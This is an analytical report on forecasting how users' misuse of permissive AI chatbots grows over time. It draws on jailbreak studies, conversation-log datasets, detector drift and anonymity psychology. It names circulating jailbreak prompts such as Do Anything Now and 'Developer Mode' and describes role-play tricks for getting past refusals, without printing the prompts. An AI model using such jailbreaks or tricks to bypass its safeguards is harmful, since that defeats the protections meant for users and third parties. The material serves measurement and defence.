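# Predicting how users' attempts to misuse permissive AI models grow over time

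## What escalating probing means and what can be measured

When a company opens an AI model to the public, some users ask for things the company's rules forbid. Some are curious or bored, some want the forbidden thing, and some are annoyed by a refusal they found silly. Companies respond with usage rules, training that makes a model refuse certain requests, and software that detects misuse. All of this takes money and staff, so it helps to know how much misuse to expect. A misuse forecast is an estimate of how many such requests users will make, what kinds they will be, and how the number will change in the weeks after release.

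Before releasing a chatbot that refuses very little, a company has to estimate how much misuse to expect in week 1 and in week 20. Misuse in week 1 depends mostly on who signs up. By week 20, the early users may have pushed further or lost interest, other people will have joined, and the company may have changed the model.

### The basic terms

A *probing attempt* is a request in which a user tries to get an AI model to produce something its rules forbid, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If a homework helper for children has a rule against swearing, a pupil who types "teach me a rude word" has made a probing attempt. A *prober* is a user who makes at least one probing attempt in the period counted. The period matters because a count over a year will include many people who would be missed in a count over one week.

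A *jailbreak* is a prompt or conversation written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, the same pupil might ask the homework helper to play a pirate with a foul-mouthed parrot, and then ask what the parrot is saying. The pupil's plain request for a rude word was a probing attempt but not a jailbreak, because the pupil did nothing to get around a refusal.

A *permissive model* is a model or feature that complies with a large share of the requests that comparable services refuse. A story-writing bot that supplies the parrot's curses when first asked, where rival bots decline, is permissive about swearing, though it may be strict about other things. Whether a request counts as a probing attempt depends on the company's written rules, not on whether the model refuses. If the company rewrites its rules in week 10 to allow swearing, the count of attempts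 will drop immediately, even if users keep making the same requests.

A *red team* consists of people or programs that attack a model on its developer's behalf to find failures. Three employees who spend an afternoon trying to make the homework helper swear are a red team. Their messages may look just like a prober's, so the company should label their accounts to avoid counting its own staff as misusers.

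Researchers do not agree on what a jailbreak is. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines jailbreaking by intent, as submitting prompts designed to bypass safeguards and obtain harmful content. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) defines it by outcome, so any conversation that ends in harmful content counts, whatever the user meant. The study used software to score text for toxicity and recorded a successful jailbreak where both the user's and the model's words scored high. This method could count a historian's discussion of a slur with a chatbot as a jailbreak and miss a polite request for a burglary plan.

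Measured rates of misuse can vary greatly with the definition and period chosen. In the summer of 2024, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly. About 28% of those who answered the question said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused, half of them once and half several times. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined public requests to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, over five weeks in February and March 2026. Of the 19,998 users in the sample who had Grok make an image, 839 (4.2%) obtained at least one sexualised picture of a real person who had not consented. The two figures are compatible because the British survey relies on people's memory of their whole history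 with chatbots and includes any forbidden subject, while the Grok study covers one kind of abuse over five weeks and excludes requests that Grok turned down.

Not everyone behind the 28% wanted to cause harm, either. Entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and looking for specific information were about equally common motives. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene. Another said the chatbot had misread a harmless request, so that person was not a prober as defined above.

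### What grows when probing escalates

"Misuse is escalating" can mean that there are more users, that a larger share of users probe, that each prober makes more attempts, that attempts are more severe or more sophisticated, or that the model fulfills more of them. In the strict sense, *escalation* is growth in the number of probers, in attempts per prober, or in the severity or sophistication of attempts. Forecasters have to specify which of these they are predicting.

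The total number of attempts is the number of users, times the share who probe, times the attempts per prober. All three factors can rise without any individual's behavior changing. Suppose a service has only three kinds of user: people who never probe, people who make one attempt a week, and people who make ten. Nobody switches groups or leaves.

| | Week 1 | Week 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who never probe | 9,500 | 28,200 |
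| Users who make 1 attempt a week | 450 | 1,500 |
| Users who make 10 attempts a week | 50 | 300 |
| All users | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Share who probe | 5% | 6% |
| Attempts per prober | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Total attempts | 950 | 4,500 |

Attempts have grown almost fivefold because the service tripled in size and the newcomers included a larger share of persistent probers. An analyst who saw only the last three rows could easily mistake this for users getting bolder. Departures can mislead in the same way. If nobody joined and the 450 occasional probers left, attempts per prober would rise from 1.9 to 10 while total attempts fell from 950 to 500.

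If individual users go further with each attempt, it makes sense for the company to step in early, after a user's first or second attempt. If attempts are growing because new users are arriving, stepping in early with existing users will do little to slow that growth, and the company needs a forecast of sign-ups more than a model of how individual users' behavior changes.

A pattern much like the one in the table has appeared on a real service, though in ordinary use rather than misuse. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 apparently new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024, and compared them with daily samples of conversations from the whole service. Across the service, messages became more complex and tasks became harder. Individual users barely changed, and where they did, the shift was about a third as large as the population's.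 Moderately active users even sent fewer messages per conversation over time, while the overall average rose. The trend came from users who joined later and behaved differently from the start. The study is good evidence that a population trend can be a poor guide to individuals, but weaker evidence that individual probers don't escalate, because it measured averages, which could hide a small minority who went steadily further.

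Attempts per prober is an average that hides large differences between users. In the Grok sample, 669 of the 839 users had one confirmed case each. The other 170 accounted for 56% of all cases, and the nine most active users alone accounted for a fifth. Fontana and colleagues worked from a sample of conversations, so some users with one confirmed case may well have made other requests that the sample missed. A company with this pattern could remove a good part of its problem by suspending a handful of accounts, and its forecast for week 20 would depend on whether a few more users like those nine appeared.

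*Severity* is the harm an output would do if the model produced it, and *sophistication* is the skill that went into the request. A request can be high in one and low in the other. The pirate's parrot, for example, takes some ingenuity but hurts nobody. On X, the most common abusive requests were to make a person's clothing more revealing or to change it for a sexualised outfit, which takes no skill but can seriously harm the person in the picture. Sophistication may also not grow much. Creo and colleagues compared conversations on twelve measures of complexity, including length, vocabulary and predictability, and found almost no difference between those they classed as jailbreaks and ordinary chat. Their toxicity scores will have missed some politely worded attacks, which might be the more sophisticated ones. Still, a company that relies on sophisticated prompts as its sign of trouble could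 take a long time to notice misuse.

The *compliance rate* is the share of probing attempts that the model fulfils. It describes the model and its filters, but people readily mistake it for a fact about users because victims and journalists see only the fulfilled requests. The 950 attempts of week 1 would yield 760 forbidden outputs at a compliance rate of 80%, but only 190 at 20%. Creo and colleagues found a real example in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. The toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly level over time, but the toxicity of the replies fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed down, which the researchers attributed to a model update. Anyone who counted only toxic replies would have wrongly reported that misuse was falling.

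How readily a model complies also affects how many attempts users make. A user who wants one forbidden picture may need ten tries with a strict model and one with a permissive model. In the British survey, 351 people had seen a chatbot refuse something, and 231 people, about two-thirds of that number, said they had tried to get past a refusal. So refusals provoke jailbreaks, and a company that loosens its model may see fewer jailbreaks even as forbidden output increases. Grosse and Ebert asked about jailbreaking only after a respondent had reported a refusal, so their survey doesn't count people who asked for something forbidden and got it straight away.

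### Disinhibition and a chat with a machine

The usual reason for expecting users to go further with a chatbot than they would elsewhere is *online disinhibition*, the tendency to say or do online what one would hold back in person. In *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, the psychologist Suler (2004) distinguished a benign form, in which people confide in others or show unusual kindness, from a toxic form, which includes abuse, threats and visits to places they would avoid offline. He proposed six factors behind both forms. He was writing about e-mail, message boards and chat rooms, where people communicate with other people, so each factor may or may not apply to chatbots.

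*Invisibility* applies best to chatbots. Suler meant that nobody sees the writer's face and the writer sees no frown or sigh in return, which is entirely true of a text chat with a machine. *Dissociative anonymity*, the sense that online acts cannot be traced to the rest of one's life, is more likely when a user has a throwaway account than when they pay by credit card or log in through an employer. *Minimization of status and authority* plausibly applies too. In Suler's account, authority loses force online because dress, body language and surroundings are missing, and a chatbot's refusal has none of these. *Dissociative imagination*, the feeling that what happens online belongs to a game with its own rules, fits role-play especially well, which is also a common form of jailbreak.

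The remaining two factors assume that another person is involved. *Asynchronicity* means not having to face somebody's immediate reaction, as when someone posts an angry message and walks away. A chatbot answers within seconds, but there is no person whose reaction the user might dread. *Solipsistic introjection* means experiencing another person's messages as a voice in one's head, with a character partly made up by the reader. Users may do something similar with a chatbot they have grown fond of, but the idea was developed to describe absent human companions and seems hard to apply to someone testing a filter.

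Users may also feel less restrained with a machine for a reason not on the list, which is that they don't expect it to judge them. *If it doesn't have a soul, it doesn't hurt?*, a study of people who bully chatbots, suggests that users may see a chatbot as unable to retaliate or to remember them badly. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, use the term machine-mediated disinhibition for the general idea that people relax because the other party cannot judge them. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation with a chatbot, with a doctor through a computer, or with a doctor face to face. Reported disinhibition did not differ significantly between the three groups, and people were less willing to confide in the chatbot than in the face-to-face doctor. The comparison between the chatbot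 and the doctor on a computer is unreliable because most people in the second of these groups also thought they had chatted with a machine. Admitting to a symptom is also very different from breaking a rule. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, cites an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which people told a computer interviewer more about their symptoms than they told a human one.

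The theory is also hard to use in a forecast because the meaning of "disinhibition" is unsettled. Wen and Miura (2023), in *Online Disinhibition*, point out that Suler never defined the term exactly, and that later researchers have applied it to features of the internet, to a state of mind and to the resulting behaviour. They would keep it for the state of mind. That seems right here, because a person can feel unrestrained and still not want to ask for anything forbidden. Under this definition, a survey that finds widespread disinhibition is not enough to estimate the number of probing attempts.

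*Deindividuation* is a supposed loss of self-awareness that weakens people's restraint when they are in a group or anonymous. Vilanova, Beria and colleagues (2017), in *Deindividuation*, trace the idea to Gustave Le Bon, who wrote about crowds in the 1890s.

The rival *social identity account* holds that anonymous people follow the norms of the group they identify with, rather than losing their standards. If so, anonymity would make a member of a jailbreaking forum probe more, but might make a nurse logged in as part of a hospital team probe less.

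### What the forecast is for

No published study appears to follow a whole user population from disinhibition to jailbreak attempts. Such a study would have to measure how restrained people felt when they joined, log all their later requests, including those the model refused, and track who arrived and who left. The Copilot study tracks arrivals and individual histories but doesn't cover misuse. The British survey reports attempts without dates, and the Grok study includes dates but leaves out refused requests. A forecaster therefore has to combine evidence from different services, years and countries, and should state the assumptions used to combine it.

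The company needs the result for three decisions, the first of which is what to red-team. Testers cannot try everything, and the form of misuse attempts changes over time. This change, called *drift*, makes older detectors and test sets less accurate.

A provider also has to decide at what threshold its detector flags a message. Any detector has a *false positive rate*, the share of harmless messages it flags, and a *false negative rate*, the share of misuse it misses. How many of the flags are correct also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all messages or accounts that are truly misuse, which has to come from the forecast.

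Finally, the company must decide whether to show users an *accountability cue*, a visible sign that conduct is seen, recorded, attributable or punishable, such as a notice that staff review flagged conversations. Suppose it adds the notice in week 10 and attempts fall by week 12. The notice may have caused the fall, or bored users may have left, as in the example above. To separate these explanations, the company needs an estimate of how many attempts there would have been in week 12 without the notice or, better, a group of users who never saw it.

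## Counting probing attempts in real conversation logs

Forecasting probing attempts starts with counting past ones. A company that already runs a chatbot can count them in its own logs, but one about to launch its first chatbot has to use rates from public logs, the best-studied of which date from 2023 and early 2024.

### A counting procedure

Probing attempts can be counted by message, conversation or account. If a pupil asks the homework helper for a rude word in ten different ways during one chat, the log contains ten probing messages, one probing conversation and one probing account. Counting messages is useful for estimating a detector's workload. Counting conversations is better for requests that look harmless one message at a time. Fontana and colleagues classified whole conversations on X because a request to move a costume from one picture to another becomes abusive only in light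 of the pictures. Only counting accounts can show whether attempts are rising because more people are trying or because the same people are trying more often.

Next, someone has to define an attempt in writing and check that different reviewers apply the definition the same way. The three Grok researchers independently labelled 200 conversations. Their agreement on whether the user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person was about 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed over whether a picture showed a real person, whether it was intimate, and how to judge a conversation with a missing image. A company whose reviewers differ this much should write rules for the disputed cases before counting attempts, because otherwise a change of reviewer may look like a change in users' behaviour.

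Nobody can read every message, so software does most of the labelling. Its mistakes matter a lot because attempts are rare. Suppose the 10,000 users in week 1 of the earlier table sent 200,000 messages, of which 950 were probing attempts. A detector with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.5% would flag 855 of the attempts and about 995 harmless messages. The company would count 1,850 attempts, nearly twice the real number. If it knows the detector's error rates, it can work backwards:

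true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

Here the flagged rate is 1,850 in 200,000, or 0.925%. Subtracting 0.5% and dividing by 0.895 gives 0.475%, which is 950 messages. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest keeps this correction in reserve in case false positives make up too much of its daily figures. The paper notes that when violations are rare, false positives distort the estimate far more than missed cases do. If 0.1% of items break the rules, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong.

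The corrected count is accurate only if the error rates used to calculate it are accurate. If the detector's real false positive rate were 0.6% and the company believed it was 0.5%, the corrected count would be about 1,170 instead of 950. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, reviewers would have to label about 19,000 harmless messages by hand. Reading the 1,850 flagged messages and removing the false alarms takes less work. Fontana and colleagues did this with their 2,643 flagged conversations, using a single reviewer so that fewer people had to see the images. The reviewer confirmed 1,526. Without this check, they would have put the rate of abuse at 5.28% of image conversations instead of 3.05%.

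Reviewing flagged messages doesn't reveal the attempts that the detector missed. In the example, 95 of these are among 198,150 unflagged messages, about one in 2,100, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues sample riskier-looking items more often, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. An attempt with a 1-in-10 chance of selection counts as ten attempts, and one with a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as a thousand. Items that the software scores as safe must keep some chance of selection, or a new kind of attempt might never appear in the sample.

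User complaints can't replace counting attempts in the logs. At Pinterest, the share of views that went to forbidden content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Complaints are probably even less useful for a private chatbot, where often only the person who made the request sees the conversation.

Finally, the company should divide each week's count by the number of active users, and report the share who probe separately from the attempts per prober. It should also group users by when they joined, so that an influx of new users isn't mistaken for a change in how existing users behave. Total messages make a poor denominator because automated traffic can account for so many of them. A surge in automated translation jobs, for example, would lower the rate of misuse per message even if human users behaved exactly as before. In the newest version of WildChat, the log of people who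 got free access to OpenAI's models, Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes caused by identical templates for jobs such as translation, and they excluded everything from September 2024 onwards. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that two blocks of highly specific conversations together made up more than a fifth of a sample from the same log.

### Two million conversations and the arms race

Creo and colleagues searched for attempts on a much larger scale and defined them much more loosely. They pooled 2,224,629 conversations from six collections. About nine-tenths came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the latter a log of visitors trying out and comparing chatbots. The rest came from ShareGPT, where people published chats they liked, from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection, and from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023 and 2024. Using a toxicity score cut-off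 of 0.5, they counted 36,288 conversations as successful jailbreaks. They counted another 73,941, in which only the user's words scored above the cut-off, as unsuccessful ones. Together these were 5% of all the conversations.

That 5% is a poor base rate because it averages over contest hackers, volunteers and ordinary users. It also depends on the scoring software, which was OpenAI's for LMSYS-Chat-1M and the open-source tool Detoxify for most of the rest. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran both tools on the same user messages. Detoxify flagged 8.1% and OpenAI's tool flagged 6.1%, but only 3.7% of messages were flagged by both. Of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, 89% were sexual. A service that permits erotic fiction would have to count many of those as ordinary use, and a service worried about weapons would learn almost nothing from the total.

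A stricter definition gives a very different number. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, took about 19,700 WildChat prompts from 2023, generated a reply to each with an open model, and read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose replies a toxicity filter flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.3% of all the prompts. The count is low because they included only reusable jailbreaks that work with any forbidden request, and they would have missed any that got a clean reply. Still, toxic output was a poor guide to whether a user had tried to get around a refusal.

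Creo and colleagues concluded that their data contradict the popular idea of an escalating arms race between attackers and defenders. In their view, human ingenuity limits how sophisticated attacks become, while defences keep improving. Their evidence of change over time comes only from WildChat, because the other collections are undated or cover short periods. The complexity of users' messages hardly changed from month to month, and the average shift in their toxicity was −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference. The drop in toxic replies around the June 2023 model update measured 0.22 on the same scale. In April and May, Zhao and colleagues' software had flagged the model's replies more often than users' messages.

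The number of attempts can change even when average toxicity and complexity stay flat. For example, if a service triples in size and the mix of users stays the same, attempts will triple but the averages won't change.

The toxicity label often misses polite attacks, so any complexity they have counts towards the average for ordinary chat. The finding that jailbreaks are no more complex than other conversations is therefore largely about rude and sexual messages, many of which were not jailbreaks in the sense used here.

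It is also unclear whether users' ingenuity limited how clever their jailbreaks were. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating online, and five of the seven most prominent ones drew a toxic reply more than 60% of the time. A user who can paste in a prompt that usually works has no reason to write a cleverer one. Users could start writing cleverer jailbreaks once models refuse more, but the version of WildChat that Creo and colleagues used ends by May 2024, so it would miss any later change.

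Over roughly a year, the messages people sent to OpenAI's models through WildChat did not become noticeably more toxic or more elaborate. A forecaster can reasonably assume that most attempts will be plainly written, but this data gives no grounds for assuming that the number of attempts will stay level.

### How form drifts while complexity stays flat

Piet and colleagues built their dataset to find out how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. It holds 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. With its false positive rate held at 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

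This is consistent with flat complexity, because Creo and colleagues measured general properties such as length, repetition and variety of vocabulary, whereas a detector learns particular wordings. Pupils might get the homework helper to swear through a pirate's parrot in March and through a sailor's diary in October. The two prompts could score the same on every measure of complexity, but a detector trained on the parrot prompt might miss the diary one. Among the real jailbreaks, one of the most popular in June 2023 was a prompt for ChatGPT to act as if it were in a "Developer Mode", and different templates dominated at other times of the year.

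Drift makes an unchanged detector gradually undercount attempts. In this dataset the effect was small. With a steady 1,000 attempts a week, detections would fall from 998 to 945, a much smaller error than false positives can cause. A sudden change in attack method would cause a larger undercount. Piet and colleagues also tested two types of machine-generated attack that were absent from the training data, counting only attacks that had produced harmful replies. Even a detector they retrained every week caught only 10% of one type and 14% of the other. A company therefore needs to keep labelling fresh samples by hand, because a false negative rate measured on old attacks may be far too low for new ones.

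The dataset cannot show how common jailbreaks are, because the researchers decided how many to include. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from just 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on which prompts worked. The researchers drew ten templates for each day, so the number of these attempts cannot rise or fall over time. Half the draws favoured the templates with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The researchers then filled in each template with a harmful request, mostly taken from other datasets. Another 900 or so jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, where people post prompts whether or not anyone uses them.

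The drift is partly simulated too, because it follows votes on a website rather than attempts on a service. The researchers also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade this detector. If they had been, misses would probably have grown faster.

### Who probes, and how often

Logs rarely show why someone made an attempt. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who had been trying to make chatbots misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The participants included professors, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a weed farm. Most did it in their own time because they were curious or found it fun. Many also worried about what the technology might do if nobody exposed its weaknesses. Some did it for a living or hoped to, and many mentioned the attention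 that a good example could earn on social media. Their games included trying to get a recipe for methamphetamine or instructions for raising the dead. Outside the professional red teams, most people spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack.

These motives probably lead to different patterns over time. A curious person may stop after learning the answer and return when a new model appears. Someone who wants sexual pictures of a neighbour has a reason to come back for as long as the service supplies them. If so, a count from the first week after a launch will include many people who would have left anyway. Inie and colleagues didn't follow anyone over time, so this is a guess.

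Their interviews also cannot show what share of probers mean harm. They approached the most active people in public discussions and then asked them for further names. All interviewees denied wanting to do harm, but people with criminal plans are unlikely to post about them or accept an interview.

Personal traits don't seem to help much in predicting who will probe. In the British survey, Grosse and Ebert found that women were 26% of those who had tried to get past a refusal but 42% of the whole sample. Very new and very long-standing users were both more likely to have tried than people in between. But when they put such traits into a regression, none reliably predicted who would try.

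Past attempts are more informative, because a small number of accounts can produce a large part of the total, as in the Grok sample. WildChat offers a rougher view of the same thing. Zhao and colleagues counted how often seven well-known jailbreak prompts appeared and from how many users:

| Prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Uses with a toxic reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
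| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

Narotica has the most uses and Do Anything Now has the most users, so which one looks like the bigger problem depends on whether we count uses or users. The low success rate of Do Anything Now may mean that the model had been trained to refuse it, or that people often tested it with a harmless question, which would not have produced a toxic reply.

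The user counts in this table are unreliable because WildChat required no account, so researchers identify its users by their IP addresses. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some people's addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, which makes one persistent prober look like several occasional ones. A shared office or university connection makes several people look like one. Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses from the newer WildChat log if they looked shared or were implausibly busy, which discarded only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of the newer log's 2.6 million users have a single conversation, but some of these users must be the same people on different connections.

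The Grok sample doesn't have this problem because posts on X belong to accounts. It is therefore the better evidence on concentration, even though it covers only one kind of abuse over five weeks. A forecaster should treat its exact proportions as one example. A company will have to measure for itself how unevenly attempts are spread across a text chatbot's users, and whether the same few people keep making the most attempts for months.

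### What the logs leave out

Newer public logs would let someone repeat Creo and colleagues' work on more recent models. The extended WildChat runs to July 2025. *ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations that people made public on five chatbot services, and 6.8% to 9.7% of these conversations contain toxic user messages, depending on the scoring software. *@GrokSet* (2026) contains 182,707 public threads in which X users talked to Grok.

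| Log | Period | How conversations got in |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April–August 2023 | Visitors came to test and compare models |
| WildChat, first version | April 2023–May 2024 | Users got free access and agreed to publication |
| WildChat, extended | April 2023–July 2025 | As above, with much automated traffic later on |
| *ShareChat* | April 2023–October 2025 | Users made a conversation public |
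| *@GrokSet* | March–October 2025 | Users addressed Grok in public |
| Grok image sample | February–March 2026 | Grok made an image in public |

How each dataset collects conversations affects whose conversations it contains. Visitors to a site for comparing models came to test them, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that they tended to send adversarial and explicit prompts early on. People who publish a conversation choose one they are happy for others to see. WildChat's terms could bias it in either direction. Having to agree to publication would deter people planning a crime, but free access without an account may have attracted people who wanted erotica and didn't want it in their own ChatGPT history. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users behave like the most active users of Microsoft's Copilot, so rates from WildChat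 may not apply to a service used mostly by casual users.

Some material also disappears before researchers can collect it. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images for 1,436 of their 51,477 conversations, probably because users had deleted them or X had removed them. If moderators removed the worst images first, the remaining conversations understate the abuse. The sample also excludes anything people asked Grok in private.

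Other attempts never reach a company's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it at home, where no company logs or restricts its use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 such models that do not refuse harmful requests, 25 of them with more than a million downloads each. Download counts can overstate the number of users, because one developer's automated scripts can fetch the same model thousands of times. But even a modest number of home users would complicate a forecast. If a service becomes stricter and its most persistent probers switch to a model at home, the company will log fewer attempts even though these people are making the same requests as before.

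Suspended users who return with new accounts also distort the count. If a prober makes ten attempts, is suspended, and makes ten more from a new account, that person appears in the log as two probers with ten attempts each. The number of probers is then too high, the attempts per prober are too low, and the returning prober looks like a new user. A company may be able to link the accounts through payment details or devices, but outside researchers usually can't.

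Finally, an attacker who has found a working method has good reason not to use it on a monitored service until it matters, because every use gives the company a chance to notice the method and block it. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed published their discoveries instead, which is why researchers could find them. A log can show no sign of a working method because nobody has one or because somebody is saving one, and a forecaster can't distinguish these cases by improving the sampling or labelling.

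## What anonymity does to behaviour, and which findings held up

WildChat's users didn't need an account. A company that asks its users for a phone number or a credit card has to estimate how much less they will probe than WildChat's did, if at all. Psychologists have run experiments on anonymity and bad behaviour since the 1950s, but few resemble typing alone to a machine, and some of the best-known results contradict each other.

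### Experiments on losing restraint

Deindividuation theory holds that anonymous people lose self-awareness and restraint. In 1969 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo tested it by asking women to give electric shocks to a stranger. The shocks were fake, but the women believed they were real. Some wore hoods in a dimly lit room, and others wore large name tags. As Vilanova and colleagues recount, the hooded women gave longer shocks. Zimbardo then ran a similar experiment with Belgian soldiers, but this time the hooded participants gave shorter shocks than those who showed their faces and went by their names. He thought the hooded soldiers, who sat in separate cubicles, had felt isolated and self-conscious.

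*Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters* (Diener, Beaman and colleagues, 1976) studied the question outside the laboratory. At 27 homes in Seattle, a woman told visiting children to take one sweet each and then left the room. A hidden observer recorded which children took more than one sweet or took coins from a nearby bowl. At some of the homes, the woman first asked the children for their names and addresses and repeated them aloud.

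| Share of children who stole | Gave name and address | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Child alone | 7.5% of 40 | 21.4% of 42 |
| Child in a group | 20.8% of 384 | 57.2% of 297 |

Most chatbot users are alone, so the top row is the relevant one, but its evidence is weaker. It compares 3 thieves with 9, a difference that could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of 29 percentage points. The effect in groups was much clearer, but there the children also copied each other. In anonymous groups, at least one other child stole in 83% of the groups where the first child to reach the bowls stole, compared with only 11% of those where the first child didn't.

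The anonymous children may have stolen because, unlike children who had just given the woman their address, they didn't expect a call to their parents. They needn't have lost any self-awareness. In another version, the woman said she would hold the smallest child responsible for any missing sweets. In that version, 10.5% of the children stole when she knew everyone's name and 80% when she knew nobody's, perhaps because they realised that she couldn't find even the child she had made responsible.

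In 1982 the psychologists Prentice-Dunn and Rogers tried to separate the effects of losing self-awareness from those of having nothing to fear. Vilanova and colleagues describe how 48 male students gave fake shocks. Some thought the researchers would record their choices and that they would meet the victim afterwards, while others expected neither. The researchers also used dim light and loud rock music to distract some students from themselves. Both the distraction and the lack of consequences made students more aggressive, but only the distraction reduced their awareness of their own thoughts and feelings. Students who expected no consequences but weren't distracted seem to have simply worked out that they could get away with it. A chatbot user with a throwaway account may well make the same calculation, without the frenzy that deindividuation theory describes.

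### Following the group instead

In a 1979 experiment by Johnson and Downing, participants dressed in nurses' uniforms gave weaker shocks than those dressed in robes like the Ku Klux Klan's. The costumes in earlier experiments might therefore have affected behaviour by suggesting a role, as well as by hiding people's identity. This fits the social identity account, in which anonymous people follow group norms.

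Postmes and Spears (1998), in *Deindividuation and antinormative behavior*, pooled 60 studies to compare the two explanations. As Vilanova and colleagues summarise it, anonymity among group members had only a small and inconsistent effect on whether people broke general social norms. People in these conditions followed the norms of their situation much more consistently. The analysis therefore gave little support to a general loss of restraint. However, anonymity towards people outside the group did consistently increase bad behaviour. This exception matters for forecasting because an AI company is an outsider that can suspend accounts.

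*Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Postmes, Spears and colleagues, 2001) tested the social identity account more directly. In groups of three or four, 75 students discussed by computer how an overstretched hospital should cope. Beforehand, they unscrambled sentences about either efficiency or kindness. Anonymous groups then proposed solutions that matched those sentences, but groups with everyone's photograph on the screen did not. In a second experiment, students who hadn't read such sentences picked up the approach from those who had, again only in anonymous groups.

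The design has two weaknesses. The first experiment had only 21 groups, split across four conditions. It also relied on behavioural priming, the idea that reading certain words changes how people act shortly afterwards. The researchers cited a 1996 set of priming experiments in support, but other laboratories later failed to reproduce the most famous one.

*The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* (Huang and Li, 2016) pooled 23 results from 13 articles, covering 2,042 people. The average correlation between anonymity and conformity was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24), where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Hiding people's pictures had a larger effect (0.33) than withholding personal details such as hobbies (0.04, not significant). The true average may be lower, because the analysis included only journal articles, and journals tend to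 favour positive results.

That confidence interval applies to the average across studies, but a forecaster needs to know the likely effect in one new setting, which is far less certain. The 23 correlations had a variance of about 0.04, of which chance differences between samples explain about 0.01. The remaining 0.03 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.17. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of settings would have a correlation between −0.18 and 0.50, so in some settings anonymous people would conform less than identifiable ones.

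### What the two accounts predict for an AI service

Suppose a story-writing bot stops requiring users to log in. If deindividuation theory is right, a larger share of users should probe, whatever others are doing. If the social identity account is right, the effect depends on what users think is normal on the service. A public gallery full of forbidden stories should make anonymous users probe more, while a gallery of bedtime stories might make them probe less. Without a gallery, users would have no visible group to follow, so dropping the log-in should change little, except among people who bring norms from a jailbreaking forum.

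The company could test this by hiding the gallery from a random half of its anonymous users. Deindividuation theory gives no reason for the two halves to differ. If the half who can see the gallery probe more, the company would do better to moderate the gallery than to ask everyone for their names. In *Disputing deindividuation*, Reicher, Spears and colleagues (2016) similarly argue that the remedy for bad group behaviour is to change the group's norms rather than to single out individuals.

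Some research on games supports the idea that other people's behaviour matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who Is That?* describes a 2016 experiment by Zimmerman and Ybarra in which people played a game they couldn't win. Anonymous players became more aggressive if they had seen others being aggressive, and less so if they hadn't. Vilanova and colleagues report a survey of teenage gamers in Singapore by Chen and Wu. It is closer to probing because it concerned breaking a game's rules. Teenagers who often played with strangers cheated more, and their involvement in gaming groups statistically explained at least part of the link. But keen players may simply join more groups, meet more strangers and cheat more, so the survey can't show that anonymity caused the cheating.

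### Anonymity between two people

Experiments on pairs might seem a better guide to behaviour with chatbots than experiments on groups, because a conversation with a chatbot has two parties. In the experiments on pairs, anonymity has affected several kinds of behaviour, though not always for the same reason.

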